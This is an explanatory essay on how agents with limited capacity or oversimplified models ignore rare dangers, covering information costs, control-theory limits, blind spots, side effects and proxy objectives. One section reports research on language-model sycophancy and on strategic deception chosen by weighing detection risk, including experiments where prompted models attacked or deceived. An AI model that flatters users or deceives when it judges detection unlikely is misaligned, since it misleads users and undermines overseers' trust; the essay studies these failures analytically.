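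By contrast, an agent with a fixed number of distinguishable states can ignore a rare disaster to avoid a small, regular loss. Suppose the cart's controller has one state too few, so it must merge two situations. If it merges "occupied" with "empty" and enters either way, it loses $\varepsilon L$ points per trip on average. Its best alternative is to merge dry floors with damp ones, which makes it drive too slowly on dry floors and lose 0.01 points per trip. It will therefore ignore people whenever $\varepsilon L$ is below 0.01. For a one-in-a-million danger, this includes any loss below 10,000 points.

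| Chance of a person on each trip | Largest loss ignored when information has a price | Largest loss ignored with one state too few |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.4 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.3 | 10 million |

The threshold grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for the cart penalized for using information and with $1/\varepsilon$ for the cart with too few states. The rates differ because a rare signal uses very few bits on average, while a separate state takes up the same space however rarely the cart needs it. To predict whether an agent will ignore a rare danger, a designer therefore has to know which kind of limit it has.

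Both thresholds depend on how large the loss is in the agent's reward. If the designers count only the cost of a new bumper and set the penalty for a collision at 10 points, both carts ignore a one-in-a-million danger. The problem would barely be visible in the cart's own records, because it loses only 0.00001 points per trip on average, but a fleet that makes a million trips a day would hit about one person a day. Raising the penalty to 20 points would fix the cart that loses points for using information, but the cart with too few states would keep hitting people until the penalty passed 10,000.

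Agents can also neglect some actions under other measures of information. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) studies a wider family of information costs and finds that agents may still never choose an action that would be best in some situations.

### More capacity can remove a safe option

Caplin and colleagues also show that an agent can stop using an action and then return to it as information becomes easier to acquire. In one example, a consumer chooses between a safe product of known value and several risky ones. The consumer uses the safe product when information is very hard or very easy to acquire, but never in between.

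The same thing can happen to the cart. Suppose it can take a familiar route worth 0.6 points or one of ten unfamiliar routes, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. At β = 0.5, information is heavily penalized, so the cart always takes the familiar route. At β = 5, the penalty is low enough for the cart to learn something about the unfamiliar routes, and it never takes the familiar one. At β = 12, it learns enough to notice when all ten are worth 0, which happens once in 1,024 trips, and it then sometimes takes the familiar route.

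The cart at β = 5 earns more reward on average than the cart at β = 0.5, but it has lost its fallback. If a bad route is dangerous and the designers scored it as merely worthless, the extra capacity has made the cart less safe.

An agent may also neglect an option that is unlikely to be the right one. Caplin and colleagues study a choice among several options, exactly one of which is good. The agent considers only the options whose chance of being good exceeds a threshold. If the good option is worth only $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) points more than the others at β = 1, the agent considers a second option only if it accounts for more than a third of the combined probability of the first two. If the good option is worth 10 points more, the threshold falls to about 1 in 22,000. A robot looking for a leak among several valves would likewise never check a valve below the threshold, even though the leak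 might be there.

### Preparing for emergencies

In these examples the agent decides what to notice as it acts. People often have to decide in advance, because an emergency leaves no time to think. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), a working paper later published as *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), models an agent that divides a fixed number of bits between a plan for normal times and a plan for one rare event. Each bit assigned to a plan halves its typical error, which cuts the expected loss to a quarter because the loss grows with the square of the error.

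The agent divides its bits best when one more bit would be worth the same in either plan. A bit removes the same fraction of the loss in both, so the losses must be equal after the agent weights them by probability:

$$p_{\text{rare}}\times\text{loss}_{\text{rare}}\;=\;p_{\text{normal}}\times\text{loss}_{\text{normal}}$$

If normal times are 1,000 times as likely as the rare event, the expected loss from a bad plan is 1,000 times as large in the rare event as in normal times. An agent with 10 bits and equal stakes in both situations uses about 7.5 bits to plan for normal times and 2.5 for the rare event. With fewer than about 5 bits, it doesn't plan for the rare event at all.

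The agent divides its bits differently if mistakes in the rare event are more harmful. If they are 1,000 times as harmful as mistakes in normal times, it splits its bits evenly between the two plans. But as long as it uses some bits for each plan, the expected loss in the rare event is still 1,000 times the loss in normal times. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt conclude that good decisions in normal times are no evidence of good decisions in unusual times.

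This unequal loss makes sense by the agent's own measure, because the rare event adds no more to its average loss than normal times do. It becomes a problem when the agent does not bear the whole loss. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt add limited liability, a floor below which the agent's payoff cannot fall. They show that if the floor and the stakes are the same in both situations, and the floor is not too high, the agent prepares even less for the rare event. Its plan for that event is already worse, so it hits the floor more often there and gains less from improving the plan. A minimum reward would affect an artificial agent in a similar way. If the cart's reward cannot go below −10, no one can use the reward to teach it that hitting a person is worse than that.

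Maćkowiak and Wiederholt illustrate their model with the Fukushima nuclear accident. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, the staff had to vent a reactor to prevent an explosion. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity, and their improvised attempt failed. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that the manual was incomplete because the event was improbable and the plant's owner had limited liability. The case fits their model, but they chose it after the fact, and it doesn't rule out other reasons for the gap in the manual.

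They also find that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would make agents with limited liability think more about rare events. Inattention alone does not have this effect. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) cites a result by Angeletos and Sastry (2025) that competitive markets remain efficient when people's attention is limited in the same way, provided people can trade against every risk (complete markets).

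Agents can prepare even less when they learn how likely the rare event is by watching whether it happens. In one extension of the model, each quiet period lowers their estimate, so they pay less attention to the event until it occurs, and then their attention jumps. Agents also prepare less when they benefit from acting alike, because an agent has little reason to work out a good response that nobody else will follow.

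Planning for normal times helps much in an emergency only if the right actions in the two situations are closely related. If the correlation between those actions is 0.3, knowing exactly what to do in normal times removes only 9% of the variance in the agent's estimate of what to do in the emergency, compared with 81% if the correlation is 0.9.

### Thinking about extreme outcomes more often than they occur

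A well-designed agent with limited capacity may think about disasters far more often than they happen. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu) studies an agent that judges an action by imagining a few possible outcomes. Its capacity is the number of outcomes it has time to imagine.

They consider an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that loses a billion points. All its other outcomes are worth between −1 and 1, so the action loses about 1,000 points on average. If the agent samples possible outcomes at their true probabilities, it needs almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of including the disaster. With any realistic number of samples, it almost always takes the action.

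Lieder and colleagues derive a better method, in which the agent imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its gain or loss. In this example, that product is 1,000 for the disaster and at most 1 for everything else combined, so a single imagined outcome is almost certain to be the disaster. The agent then gives extreme outcomes less weight when averaging, which partly corrects for having imagined them too often. Its estimate is still biased but varies much less between attempts, so the agent makes better decisions.

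They tested whether people think this way by asking 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015 and to rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The remaining participants tended to overestimate how common the more extreme events were, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between extremity and overestimation across 37 events. Participants overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. However, they did not overestimate major injury or illness, which they also rated as extreme. Earlier research had also linked overestimation to media coverage, so the experiment supports the model without showing that memory alone causes the bias.

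These results are consistent with Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's, because in both models an agent's attention to an outcome depends on the outcome's probability multiplied by its stakes. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's agent neglects an emergency whose stakes are similar to those of normal times, but it would attend to one with much higher stakes. The disaster in Lieder and colleagues' example is a billion times worse than anything else that can happen. If the agent's reward counted the disaster as a loss of only 10 points, the disaster would appear in only about one imagined outcome in 100,000. A better way of choosing what to think about therefore helps only if the reward reflects how bad the danger is and the agent can imagine the danger at all.

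### When errors grow faster than the agent can correct them

An agent that ignores a rare danger loses at most $\varepsilon L$ points per trip on average. In an unstable environment, the loss may have no upper limit, and correcting the reward does not help.

Suppose the delivery cart balances on two wheels. Write $x(t)$ for how far it leans at step $t$:

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+u(t)+w(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the controller's correction and $w(t)$ is an unpredictable disturbance, such as a bump in the floor. If $a$ is between −1 and 1, a lean dies away by itself. If $a$ is 3, the lean triples at every step unless the controller corrects it. The controller learns about the lean only through a sensor that sends it $R$ bits per step. According to the data-rate theorem, it can keep an unstable system under control only if

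$$R>\log_2|a|$$

The reason is a race between learning and growth. Suppose the controller knows that the lean lies somewhere in a range of width $W$. With $R$ bits, the sensor can divide that range into $2^R$ parts and report which part contains the lean, so at best the range shrinks to $W/2^R$. The cart's motion then stretches it by a factor of $|a|$, and the disturbance adds its own range, $\Delta$:

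$$W_{\text{next}}=\frac{|a|}{2^R}\,W+\Delta$$

The correction $u(t)$ moves this range towards zero but doesn't make it narrower.

With $a = 3$ and one bit per step, the range grows by a factor of 1.5 each time. After 20 steps it has grown more than 3,000-fold, so an uncertainty of 1 millimetre has become more than 3 metres. With two bits per step, the factor is 0.75, and the range settles at Δ/(1 − 0.75), or four times the range of the disturbance. One extra bit per step is enough to make the cart wobble instead of falling over. In rate-distortion theory, by contrast, error rises gradually as capacity falls.

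Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out how many distinct messages a sensor needs if it must send one of a fixed set at every step. When $a$ is at least 1, the number is $a$ rounded down, plus one. A cart with $a = 3$ therefore needs four messages, or two bits. Three messages are too few, because at every step the range would shrink to a third, triple again and then grow by Δ. They note that $a$ lies between 1 and 2 in many realistic systems, so two messages, or one bit, are enough for those.

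Checking more often lowers the number of bits the controller needs per check but not the number per second, which is fixed by the cart's physics. If the lean triples every second, a controller that checks once a second needs more than 1.58 bits each time. At ten checks a second, the lean grows by only 12% between checks, so the controller needs more than 0.158 bits each time, which is still more than 1.58 bits per second.

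Some unstable systems need less capacity than the theorem's general minimum. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which $a = 4$ and the disturbance is always exactly +1 or −1. The general minimum is two bits per step, but one bit is enough here because the sensor only has to report which of the two disturbances occurred. An agent can therefore manage with less capacity if the disturbances follow a pattern it already knows.

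### Large shocks and lost messages

The calculation with ranges assumes that the disturbance never exceeds a known limit. Girish Nair and Robin Evans showed that if the disturbance can be arbitrarily large, a sensor with a fixed scale will fail at any data rate. Eventually a disturbance will push the cart far beyond the scale, and the controller will not receive an accurate position.

Kostina and colleagues solve this problem with only one bit per step when $a$ is below 2. Most of the time, the sensor uses the bit to report whether the cart leans left or right. At regular intervals, it instead reports whether the lean is still within the range the controller assumes. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the lean, then returns to normal operation. The method works because very large shocks are rare enough and because the agent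 uses some of its limited capacity to check its assumptions. A designer who looked only at ordinary performance might remove that check as a waste of bits.

The guarantee also bounds only an average of the lean, or of some power of the lean. A cart that is stable in this sense can still lean a long way from time to time, and it can fall over if the corridor is too narrow for it to recover.

Sahai and Mitter found that a large average capacity may not be enough either. In their example, $a = 1.5$ and the sensor sends the exact lean at every step, but the channel loses half the messages at random. Shannon defined capacity as the highest rate at which a channel can carry bits reliably if the receiver can wait. By that definition, this channel has infinite capacity, because a single exact number can hold unlimited information. When a message arrives, the controller cancels the lean completely.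 When the channel loses several in a row, the lean keeps growing.

The chance of losing $k$ messages in a row is $0.5^k$, and the lean grows by a factor of $1.5^k$ in that time. For the average lean, the two factors multiply to

$$(0.5\times1.5)^k=0.75^k$$

which shrinks, so the average stays bounded. For the average of the squared lean, they multiply to

$$(0.5\times1.5^2)^k=1.125^k$$

which grows without limit. After 100 steps, the average squared lean is more than 900,000 times the variance of the disturbance. If the damage from a fall depends on the square of the lean, the expected damage has no limit, even though the channel's capacity is infinite.

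Nearly all of this average comes from very rare, long runs of lost messages. A run of 20 has a chance of about one in a million and lets the lean grow more than 3,000-fold. In an unstable environment, an ordinary fault such as a lost message can thus create a rare danger, and the cart would probably still look stable in a short test.

Sahai and Mitter therefore define a stricter measure, anytime capacity. The sender receives new bits at every step, and the receiver keeps updating its estimate of all the bits so far. The chance that any bit at least $d$ steps old is still wrong must fall at least as fast as $2^{-\alpha d}$, up to a constant factor. Here α is the required reliability, and anytime capacity is the highest rate at which the channel can meet it.

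The controller needs this reliability because old mistakes keep growing. If it misjudged the lean $d$ steps ago and has not corrected the mistake, the resulting error is now $a^d$ times as large. To keep the average of $|x|^\eta$ bounded, the chance of an uncorrected mistake must shrink fast enough to offset $a^{\eta d}$. Sahai and Mitter prove that the channel must have

$$C_{\text{anytime}}(\eta\log_2 a)\;\ge\;\log_2 a$$

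where the sender can also see which messages arrived. In their example, the chance of losing $d$ messages in a row is $2^{-d}$, so the channel provides a reliability of 1. Controlling the average lean requires 0.58, and controlling the average squared lean requires 1.17. For some types of channel and sensor, they also show that enough anytime capacity guarantees that a suitable controller exists.

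Requiring zero errors would be too strict. The channel may lose any number of messages in a row, so it cannot guarantee that even one bit arrives by a fixed deadline, but it can still keep the average lean bounded. The right requirement depends on how the harm grows with the size of the error.

The difficulty is that the agent acts on what it receives. Sahai and Mitter imagine an observer who receives reports, through the same unreliable channel, about a cart that another controller has already stabilized. The observer's average squared error stays bounded because a wrong guess about the lean doesn't affect how the cart moves next. If the controller makes the same wrong guess, the next lean gets worse. A representation good enough for monitoring an unstable system may therefore be too poor for controlling it.

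### What makes an environment complex

In these results, whether a limited agent fails depends on different kinds of complexity. The rare-danger thresholds depend on how improbable the danger is and how the reward weights it. Whether the agent neglects emergencies also depends on how uncertain it is about the right response.

Under the data-rate theorem, an environment requires more capacity when errors in it grow faster. When it has several variables, Sahai and Mitter give the minimum rate as the sum of $\log_2|a|$ over the independent directions in which errors grow, where $|a|$ is the growth factor per step. A cart whose lean grows by a factor of 3 forwards and 1.5 sideways needs more than $\log_2 3 + \log_2 1.5 \approx 2.17$ bits per step. Adding a thousand variables that settle down by themselves would not change this figure. With an unreliable channel, Part II of *The necessity and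 sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that different directions may need different reliabilities, so no single number describes whether the channel is good enough. These formulas apply to linear systems. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues study the minimum rate for smooth nonlinear systems, assuming no noise.

In everyday use, complexity means something closer to the length of a description. *On the complexity of linear systems* (2023) defines a system's complexity as the number of bits needed to describe its next movements to a chosen fidelity, whether or not the system is stable. A warehouse with 10,000 shelves needs a long description, but if the shelves stay where they are, a cart that knows little about them may only take longer routes. A balancing cart with too few bits will fall over even on an empty ramp, which needs almost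 no description.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby measured complexity by the number of different disturbances an agent has to counteract. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that tries to keep some important quantity steady. If it responds in the same way to two disturbances that need different responses, the quantity will end up with two different values. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, gives the law as

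$$V(E)\;\ge\;V(D)-V(R)-K$$

$V$ is variety, which can be measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. $D$ is the set of disturbances, $R$ the set of responses, $E$ the set of outcomes, and $K$ the variety absorbed by passive protection, such as a rubber bumper. With eight disturbances, two responses and no passive protection, the outcomes have at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety, so the agent cannot reduce them to fewer than four. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby related the law to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

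The law sets a limit on complete control, which an agent may not need in order to be safe. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, moving randomly at a higher or a lower rate, yet finds food and avoids many different poisons. Several of the four outcomes in the example may be equally harmless, and one response may deal with many dangers. A four-wheeled cart can stop for a person, a dog, a spill or a fallen box without knowing which is in front of it. Stopping works because the cart stays upright when it does nothing. A two-wheeled cart has no such response, since it must keep measuring and correcting its lean even while standing still.

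## Can too simple a model of the world lock an agent into harmful behaviour?

An agent with plenty of bits per decision can still fail if its model of the world leaves out a danger it faces. Experience corrects many such omissions, but some models are too simple to represent the correction. An agent that relies on one of these models may keep doing harm however much evidence it collects.

### What the model leaves out

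Developers often train agents in simulators, which leave out part of the real world. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator with no ambulances. However long a car trains there, it will drive on when a real ambulance approaches, because it can't tell a road with an ambulance from a road without one.

A state in the simulator is a blind spot if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the state covers. This is a form of unplanned state merging. One bad outcome proves that a state is a blind spot, but it can't be ruled out by good outcomes, however many there are. For example, if an ambulance appears on one drive in 1,000, a car has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 drives without meeting one.

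One experiment used a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through the gaps between pipes. During training, the agent earned a small bonus for flying high. In the test version, some pipes were copper, and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near one. It could not see what a pipe was made of. It scored about −319, while an agent that got the best action from an oracle program at every step scored about 13.

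Ramakrishnan and colleagues then had the oracle correct the agent for a limited number of steps and used the corrections to train a classifier that predicts blind spots. When the agent asked for help only where the classifier predicted a blind spot, it asked 21% of the time and scored about −147, recovering roughly half of the lost reward. The method assumes blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, a car that has no concept of an ambulance may still detect an unusually large vehicle.

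The missing feature was only part of the cause. The agent had also trained in a game without copper pipes, so it had never lost 100 points for flying high. If it had trained in the test version, it could probably have learned to fly low wherever a pipe might be copper, giving up a 0.1-point bonus.

### Side effects

An agent may also observe a feature without information about why it matters. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur alongside the intended ones. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through a puddle and soak people nearby.

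They argue that a side effect does not always mean that the agent has the wrong objective. In Boston, gulls that would not move stopped self-driving cars. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward would scare the birds away, which the developers later added. The puddle is a less clear case, since a car that gives no weight to soaking people has a gap in its objective as well as in its model.

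*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) tested a remedy for the puddle problem. A simulated vehicle crossed a 15-by-15 grid, losing 2 points for each move at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby, which the vehicle's original model left out. The vehicle learned about these penalties from human feedback or by trial and error. It then planned a new route, with a limit on how many extra points it could lose on travel.

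Suppose a route has 20 squares, three of them puddles. A vehicle gets 20 penalty points if it drives fast all the way and 23 if it slows down for every puddle, so a limit of 3 extra points lets it avoid all splashing. With a limit of 1 extra point, it can slow down for only one puddle and should choose one with a pedestrian beside it. Saisubramanian and colleagues report a significant reduction in side effects across five test maps, with results averaged over 100 trials.

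The vehicle could learn this because its representation already included puddles and pedestrians. If it had not distinguished puddles near pedestrians from other puddles, it could have learned only one penalty for both. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) list a rich enough representation as a requirement for learning from feedback in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. When the agent lacks one, they suggest changing its surroundings, as Amazon did when it covered skylights to reduce glare for its warehouse robots.

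### How a wrong model can confirm itself

Feedback corrects a model only if it covers the situations the model gets wrong. In another test with Flappy Bird, an expert demonstrated the game, and a lenient reviewer then judged the places where the agent would have acted differently. The expert flew low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations included little about the dangerous states higher up. The reviewer accepted the agent's early deviations as harmless. The agent then asked for help on only 5% of steps, flew high and scored about −373, worse than never asking (−316).

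An agent that learns from its own actions can create the same gap by itself. Write $P(y\mid a)$ for the true probability of outcome $y$ after action $a$, and $P_\theta(y\mid a)$ for the probability according to a candidate model with parameters $\theta$. When the set of candidates is misspecified, even the closest one differs from the truth for some action. The best-fitting model is the one with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

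$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_a \pi(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$. An action the agent never takes has no weight, so the best-fitting model may be completely wrong about it.

In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the Berk-Nash equilibrium to describe the behaviour such an agent settles into. Suppose the agent always takes the same action. It adopts the model in its set that best fits the data this action generates, then works out which action is best according to that model. If that is the action it already takes, it has no reason to change, and the action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the model is correct.

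Imagine the delivery cart crosses a crowded lobby, where it can push through or wait. Customers approve of 60% of deliveries when it pushes through and 90% when it waits. The cart tries to maximise approval, but its model has a single parameter, $\theta$, for how much customers prefer speed to care. The model predicts approval with probability $\theta$ after pushing and $1-\theta$ after waiting. These predictions always add up to 100%, so no value of $\theta$ can match both true rates, 60% and 90%.

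If the cart always pushes, it observes 60% approval and sets $\theta$ to 0.6. It then predicts only 40% approval for waiting, so it keeps pushing. If it had started by always waiting, it would have observed 90% approval, set $\theta$ to 0.1 and kept waiting. Both actions are equilibria, and the one the cart ends up with depends on its early behaviour.

When the cart mixes the two actions, the best-fitting value is

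$$\theta^*=\pi(\text{push})\times0.6+\pi(\text{wait})\times(1-0.9)$$

If the cart waits 10% of the time as an experiment, $\theta^*$ is 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.55. It still predicts 45% approval for waiting, although waiting has earned 90%, so it still prefers to push. It would come to prefer waiting only if it waited more than 20% of the time. If the cart had one more parameter, so that each action had its own, ordinary exploration would correct the mistake within a few trials.

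An engineer could also find the problem by comparing the cart's predictions with its results, but only if the cart sometimes waits. If it never waits, its model correctly predicts 60% approval for pushing, so the comparison shows no error. The cart is pursuing approval with a bad model of how to get it, though to a bystander it would seem to value speed above people's safety.

The same model behaves differently under other approval rates:

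| Approval for pushing | Approval for waiting | Cart with one parameter | Cart with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | Settles on either action | Waits |
| 30% | 90% | Waits | Waits |
| 20% | 40% | Keeps switching | Waits |
| 60% | 30% | Pushes | Pushes |

In the 20% and 40% case, whichever action the cart takes disappoints it and makes the other look better.

### Sycophancy and deception

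*Epistemic Traps* applies this mathematics to language models. In its account of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), a language model can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. With an accurate picture of the rewards, it would correct the user whenever correcting earns approval more often than agreeing does. With the one-parameter picture, it reliably does so only if correcting earns approval more than half the time and agreeing less than half the time, so rewarding honesty more than flattery is not enough. The paper explains hallucination in the same way, with fluency in place of agreement.

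The threshold of one half comes from the assumption that the two predicted chances add up to one. A different simplification would give a different threshold, so the figure is no guide to how developers should set real rewards.

For strategic deception, the paper assumes that the agent understands the payoffs but can believe only a limited range of values for the risk of detection. In its example, honesty earns 10 points, successful deception earns 100, and detected deception loses 100. The agent is indifferent when the risk is

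$$p_{\text{critical}}=\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)}=0.45$$

If the true risk is higher than 45%, honesty is the better choice. What the agent does in the long run depends on the risks it can believe in:

| Risks the agent can believe in | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| All below 45% | It always deceives. |
| Some below and some above 45% | Honesty is stable, but the agent may still try deception. |
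| All above 45% | It is always honest. |

An agent that can only consider detection risks of up to 10% will settle on 10% when the true risk is 90%, because that is the closest value available. It then expects deception to earn 80 points on average, when it actually loses 80. If the range includes values on both sides of 45%, it may also include the true risk, in which case the model is not misspecified. But an honest agent gathers no evidence about detection, so it can't correct an estimate that is too low. If it acts on that estimate and deceives repeatedly, it learns the real risk and has reason to stop.

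### What the experiments show

The researchers tested these predictions on six language models from four developers: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. It then received a random score of 0 or 1, with one probability of scoring 1 for agreeing and another for correcting. The researchers tried 100 combinations of these two probabilities, with ten runs of 50 steps for each. The prompt included the results of the last ten steps.

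The outcomes resembled the theory's predictions. Models almost always corrected the user when correcting usually scored and agreeing usually didn't. Some runs stuck with agreeing when both usually scored. The models switched between the two most often when neither usually scored.

However, an agent with a correctly specified model could produce a similar pattern. Suppose it separately estimates each action's chance of scoring from its last ten steps, assumes 50% for any action it didn't take in those steps, and always picks the action with the higher estimate. It will tend to keep agreeing as long as that scores more than half of the time, even if correcting would score more often. If both score less than half of the time, it will keep returning to whichever it has not tried lately. Its model can represent the true probabilities, so the cause is its short memory and lack of exploration.

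The experiment recorded only actions and how often they changed, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could test them by asking each agent how likely correcting is to score. After ten rewarded agreements in a row, an agent with the one-parameter model should predict that correcting would almost never score, while an agent with separate estimates should predict a chance of about 50%.

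In the deception experiment, the prompts supplied the beliefs. One told the model that it was an optimistic hacker who put the risk of detection below 10% and rarely changed that estimate, even after failures. Another described a cautious researcher who put the risk above 90%. The "hackers" attacked almost every time, even when detection was certain, and the "researchers" almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models that follow instructions would be expected to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that they can't form other beliefs, or that they hold these beliefs without the prompt.

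A third prompt told models to estimate the risk from their results, but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These models attacked less as the true risk rose, but often still attacked some of the time when it was above 45%. The paper attributes this to the limited range of estimates. The ten-step history may also have contributed, because after ten honest steps a model no longer had any record of failing.

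### Whether better rewards can free the agent

*Epistemic Traps* concludes from these results that designers should shape what an agent can believe, and that shaping its rewards alone cannot give the same assurance. Its formulas support the narrower claim that raising the real chance of detection won't deter an agent that cannot believe the risk is high. Changing the payoffs can deter such an agent, because the critical risk depends on them.

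An agent that can believe only in risks of detection between 5% and 10% will always be honest if the penalty exceeds 1,700 points, because even a 5% risk then makes deception look worse than honesty. If the agent can believe only that the risk is zero, no penalty will work, but a reward of more than 100 points for honesty would, because deception can never earn more than 100. The sycophancy model also has a range of rewards that guarantees honesty. The paper acknowledges this but treats the fix as brittle, because a new context may shift the rewards. The deception experiment varied only the chance of detection, so it did not test whether changing the rewards works.

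In practice, designers may not control how much an agent gains from a successful deception. They can, however, train a neural network on new rewards, which changes its parameters and may change which beliefs it can form. The paper's theory excludes this option because it treats the range of beliefs as fixed, and its experiments added results to the prompt without any training. How far training can widen the range of beliefs a real model can form is an empirical question.

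The paper's preferred remedy is to make dangerous optimism impossible, for instance with a component that cannot estimate a risk as lower than a set minimum. But this is also a deliberately limited model, and it can lock an agent into caution. If the cart from the first section could never estimate the chance of a person being in the corridor as lower than 5%, it would expect to lose about 49 points by going, so it would never deliver anything.

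### What broad competence requires of a model

An agent with a badly wrong model should struggle with tasks that depend on the part it gets wrong. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this into a theorem. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices then determine a model of the environment. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ is the probability in that model, then

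$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. Suppose that each time the cart presses a button, a lift comes with some unknown probability. An experimenter could let the cart choose whether its goal for the next 50 presses is for the lift to come at most 20 times or more than 20 times. A competent cart picks the likelier goal. By changing the number 20 and noting where the cart switches goals, the experimenter can estimate the probability implied by the cart's policy.

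For an event with a probability of 50%, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ must have a model accurate to within about 11 percentage points if its goals have 51 subgoals, and about 1 point if they have 5,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 5,001 subgoals must have a model accurate to within about 3 points.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a 1% probability, the 51-subgoal agent's estimate may be off by 2.1 percentage points, so its model could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the agent would need to handle goals with about 880 subgoals for a 1% event and almost nine million for a one-in-a-million event. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent may not have to learn unlikely transitions at all. Broad competence is therefore weak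 evidence that an agent models rare dangers accurately.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. The choices in *Epistemic Traps* and the cart's choice in the lobby are both short-term, so the two theories don't conflict. But if the cart kept its one-parameter model, it could not be reliable at long-term goals that depend on how customers respond to waiting.

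A small experiment suggests that the result does not require agents to be competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal bound was uninformative. The researchers could still recover a model of the environment from the agents with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

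The theorem establishes only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. It doesn't show that the agent plans with this model or cares about the consequences the model predicts. For example, a car may predict a splash perfectly and still drive through the puddle. The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change and that the agent observes all of it. The car from the simulator without ambulances doesn't meet the last condition, because it cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about features it cannot observe.

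## What happens when the objective itself is represented too coarsely?

An agent's objective can be too coarse, just as its model of the world can. In this section, capacity means how many of the things that matter the objective's author can list, how many parameters a neural network has to represent them, or how many bits of information people can convey about what they want through ratings and comparisons. When any of these is too small, the agent pursues a proxy objective.

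### An objective that leaves things out

Suppose a building can run its carts for 10 hours a day and divides that time between deliveries ($x$ hours) and safety inspections ($y$ hours). People value both, and each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before:

$$U=\ln x+\ln y\quad\text{subject to } x+y\le10$$

The carts start with 3 hours of each. The designers then give the scheduling software an objective that names only deliveries.

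| Deliveries | Inspections | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The first four extra hours of deliveries come from idle time, so everyone gains. After that, each extra hour comes from inspections. The gain is gone by the time deliveries reach 9 hours, and from then on each tenfold cut in inspections lowers utility by about 2.3 points. The best division, 5 hours of each, would give a utility of 3.22.

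*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can name only some of them in a robot's objective. The paper proves that, under quite general conditions, if the robot settles in a final state, every unnamed attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by lowering an unnamed attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a named one.

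The proof assumes that more of any attribute is better for people and uses up more of a shared resource. It also assumes that the robot's objective increases with every attribute it includes, that the robot can trade attributes against each other freely, that it eventually optimises as far as possible, and that nobody changes the objective in the meantime.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad. Utility can become arbitrarily low only if two more conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one attribute that the objective doesn't name must be able to fall far enough. If a law required 2 hours of inspections a day, the software would stop at 8 hours of deliveries with a utility of 2.77, which is better than where it started. If people valued every hour equally, so $U=x+y$,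 then 10 hours of deliveries and no inspections would be as good as any other full schedule.

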